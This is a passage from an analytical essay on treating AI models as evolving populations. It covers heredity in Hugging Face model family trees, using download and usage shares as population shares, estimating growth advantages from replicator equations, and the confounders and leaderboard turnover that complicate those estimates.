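| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies in a population of 12 | New agents, advised by the survivors, replace the poorer half | Selection, combined with learning by new agents |
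| El and Zou | One model's weights | Training leaves out the losing message | Learning by one system |
| Ying and colleagues | One bidder's instructions | The bidder rewrites its own instructions | Learning by one system |

Training on winning messages selects among messages, but no model gains or loses population share. When a developer updates a popular model, the behaviour of every copy may change overnight while the model's share stays the same. A replicator equation whose types are models would not capture this change. The distinction between learning and selection among models also affects what might help. A regulator worried about learning would look at the feedback a developer trains on, while one worried about selection would look at which systems customers copy and drop.

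### Family trees of real models

The best source of evidence for heredity outside the laboratory is Hugging Face, where developers often record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and linked them into family trees. In one tree, a language model from IBM has 146 descendants over several generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring have offspring of their own.

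Laufer and colleagues treat a model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and intended task, as its genes. Models from the same family resemble each other more than randomly chosen models do, as expected if traits are inherited. But siblings, two models fine-tuned from the same parent, resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If changes were random, siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have changed independently.

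A simple calculation indicates how strong this pattern is. Suppose a fraction *m* of offspring change a trait, always to the same new value and independently of one another. An offspring then matches its parent with probability 1 − *m* and its sibling with probability (1 − *m*)² + *m*². Siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only if *m* is greater than one half. Licences change in about 15 per cent of cases, which would give an 85 per cent match with the parent and only 74.5 per cent between siblings. Intended tasks change in 23 per cent of cases, which is also below one half.

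The similarity between siblings must therefore come mostly from other entries, or from siblings changing together, for instance because one developer made several of them. One such entry may be the tag that records a model's parent. Siblings share this tag and their parent lacks it, so comparing it would make siblings look more alike even if they behaved differently.

Individual traits also change in clear directions. When licences change, 84 per cent of the changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive, and some appear to breach the original terms. Fine-tuned models tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to drift towards English, and their documentation is about half as long. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure or developers' habits may explain these trends.

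These are all differences between parents and offspring, so they measure transmission, not selection. Permissive licences could spread because developers change the licence when they fine-tune a model, even if permissively licensed models have no more offspring than others. To test for selection, researchers would have to compare the number of offspring of models with different traits, ideally among models that are otherwise similar. Metadata are also a poor guide to behaviour, since researchers can't tell from a licence or a list of languages whether a model flatters its users.

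Which model in this dataset is fittest depends on what the modeller counts, as in the example of Large and Small. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most offspring, while a small model that detects explicit images has the most downloads.

### Measuring shares

Download counts can serve as population shares. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) groups Hugging Face downloads by how developers made the models. Models fine-tuned on labelled examples account for 21 per cent, models with additional general training for 16 per cent, and quantised models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory, for 4 per cent. At least two fifths of downloads therefore go to modified models, which may have lost the original's safe behaviour.

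But downloads are not the same as use, because one company might download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated test might download it every hour. The counts also leave out closed models, which people use through a chatbot or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Hugging Face, which produces the counts, has a commercial interest in open models looking popular.

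Shares for closed models raise similar concerns. A service that resells access to many models can count only its own customers, who may be unusually willing to switch. A developer can choose whether to report users, revenue or tokens, and an investor has a reason to publicise whichever measure favours a company it has funded. A modeller needs to know who produced such a figure, what they counted and what they gain from the result before treating it as a population share.

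### From a share to a growth advantage

Suppose a model's share of use rises from 10 to 20 per cent in three months. In the two-type replicator equation, the ratio of the model's share to everyone else's, *x*/(1 − *x*), grows at a rate equal to the difference in fitness. If the share is *x*₁ at the start and *x*₂ after a time *t*, the growth advantage is therefore

[ln(*x*₂/(1 − *x*₂)) − ln(*x*₁/(1 − *x*₁))]/*t*

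Here the ratio rises from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The logarithm of 2.25 is about 0.81, and dividing that by three months gives an advantage of about 0.27 a month. If that advantage held, the model would reach half of all use about five months later.

The estimate can be very uncertain if the shares come from a small sample. If 20 of 200 users in one survey use the model, and 40 of 200 in a later, separate survey do, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.46 a month. The model's share could then take anywhere from 3 to 18 months to grow from 20 per cent to half. A company with millions of usage records would have almost no sampling error, but its figures might still be unrepresentative.

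### What a growth advantage leaves unexplained

An advantage of 0.27 a month does not show why the model spread, or even whether it attracted new customers. When use is measured in tokens, the same rise would occur if the model kept the same customers but each used 2.25 times as many tokens. A new feature that produces longer answers could cause such an increase.

A rival's retirement could have the same effect. Suppose models A, B and C have 10, 50 and 40 per cent of use. B's developer withdraws it, and its users divide between A and C in proportion to their existing shares, leaving A with 20 per cent and C with 80 per cent. A appears to have an advantage of 0.27 a month over the rest of the market, but it has no advantage over C, its only remaining competitor, because the ratio of their shares has not changed.

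Default settings can also move many users without any of them making a choice. If an office software company that accounts for 10 per cent of all use switches from a rival to model A, A's share rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Monthly figures would help to identify this case, because a change of default would produce a single jump, whereas steady growth at 0.27 a month would take the share from 10 per cent to 12.7, then 16 and then 20. A price cut or an advertising campaign is harder to recognise, since customers may respond gradually.

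Even when users choose a model for its own traits, those traits may be correlated. Suppose a new model is cheaper, faster and more flattering than its rivals, and its share rises. Users could be choosing it for any of the three traits. If they chose it only for its price, flattery would still become more common, just as inaccuracy did in the arithmetic market. But the remedy would be different, because the developer could train the model to flatter less without losing customers.

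Changing one cause at a time is the most convincing way to separate these causes. A company could randomly assign its customers different default models and record how many switch. If a developer cuts a model's price without altering the model, and rivals do nothing new at the same time, the change in its growth advantage roughly measures the effect of price. The simulated shopping in Magentic Marketplace allows cleaner tests of this kind, but only on AI buyers. Without such a comparison, real usage data can show that a type is spreading but not which trait is responsible.

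### Does fitness stay constant for long enough?

Estimating a growth advantage over three months assumes that the advantage stays roughly constant over that period. Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, give reason for caution about this assumption. Its Capabilities Index combines language models' results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

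A three-month window would therefore often include at least one change of leader. Suppose a model grows at 0.27 a month relative to the rest of the market for the seven weeks it leads, then shrinks at the same rate for the next six weeks. Its estimated advantage over the whole period would be close to zero, although its actual advantage was never near zero. A shorter window would reduce this problem but require more data. In seven weeks, an advantage of 0.27 a month raises a share only from 10 to 14.7 per cent, and distinguishing this from no change would take two surveys of roughly 400 people each.

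However, the model that leads a benchmark index is not necessarily the fittest. Customers may not notice a small difference in capability, or may stay with an older model because it is cheap or switching is inconvenient. Some changes of leader may also not reflect real differences in capability. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, o1 scores 142.7 (90 per cent interval 140.9 to 143.7) and the next record-setter, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), so their intervals overlap. The 17 changes are good evidence that one influence on fitness is unstable, but shares could still move much more smoothly than the index does.

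A modeller can also estimate how a model's growth depends on its distance from the frontier, which may be more stable than an individual model's advantage. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model that never changes falls behind by nearly 1.2 points a month. Suppose each point lowers its monthly growth rate by 0.05 (an invented figure). A model that starts with a 10 per cent share and a growth advantage of 0.27 a month would stop gaining share after about 4.6 months, at roughly 17 per cent. With a constant advantage, it would reach 28 per cent by then.

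Researchers can also choose types that last longer than a single release, such as all models from one developer, all models with published weights, or a system prompt that customers keep when they change models. This makes it easier to collect enough data but can hide important differences. If a developer's new model is less honest than the one it replaces, most of the developer's users could move to the new model while the developer's share stayed constant.
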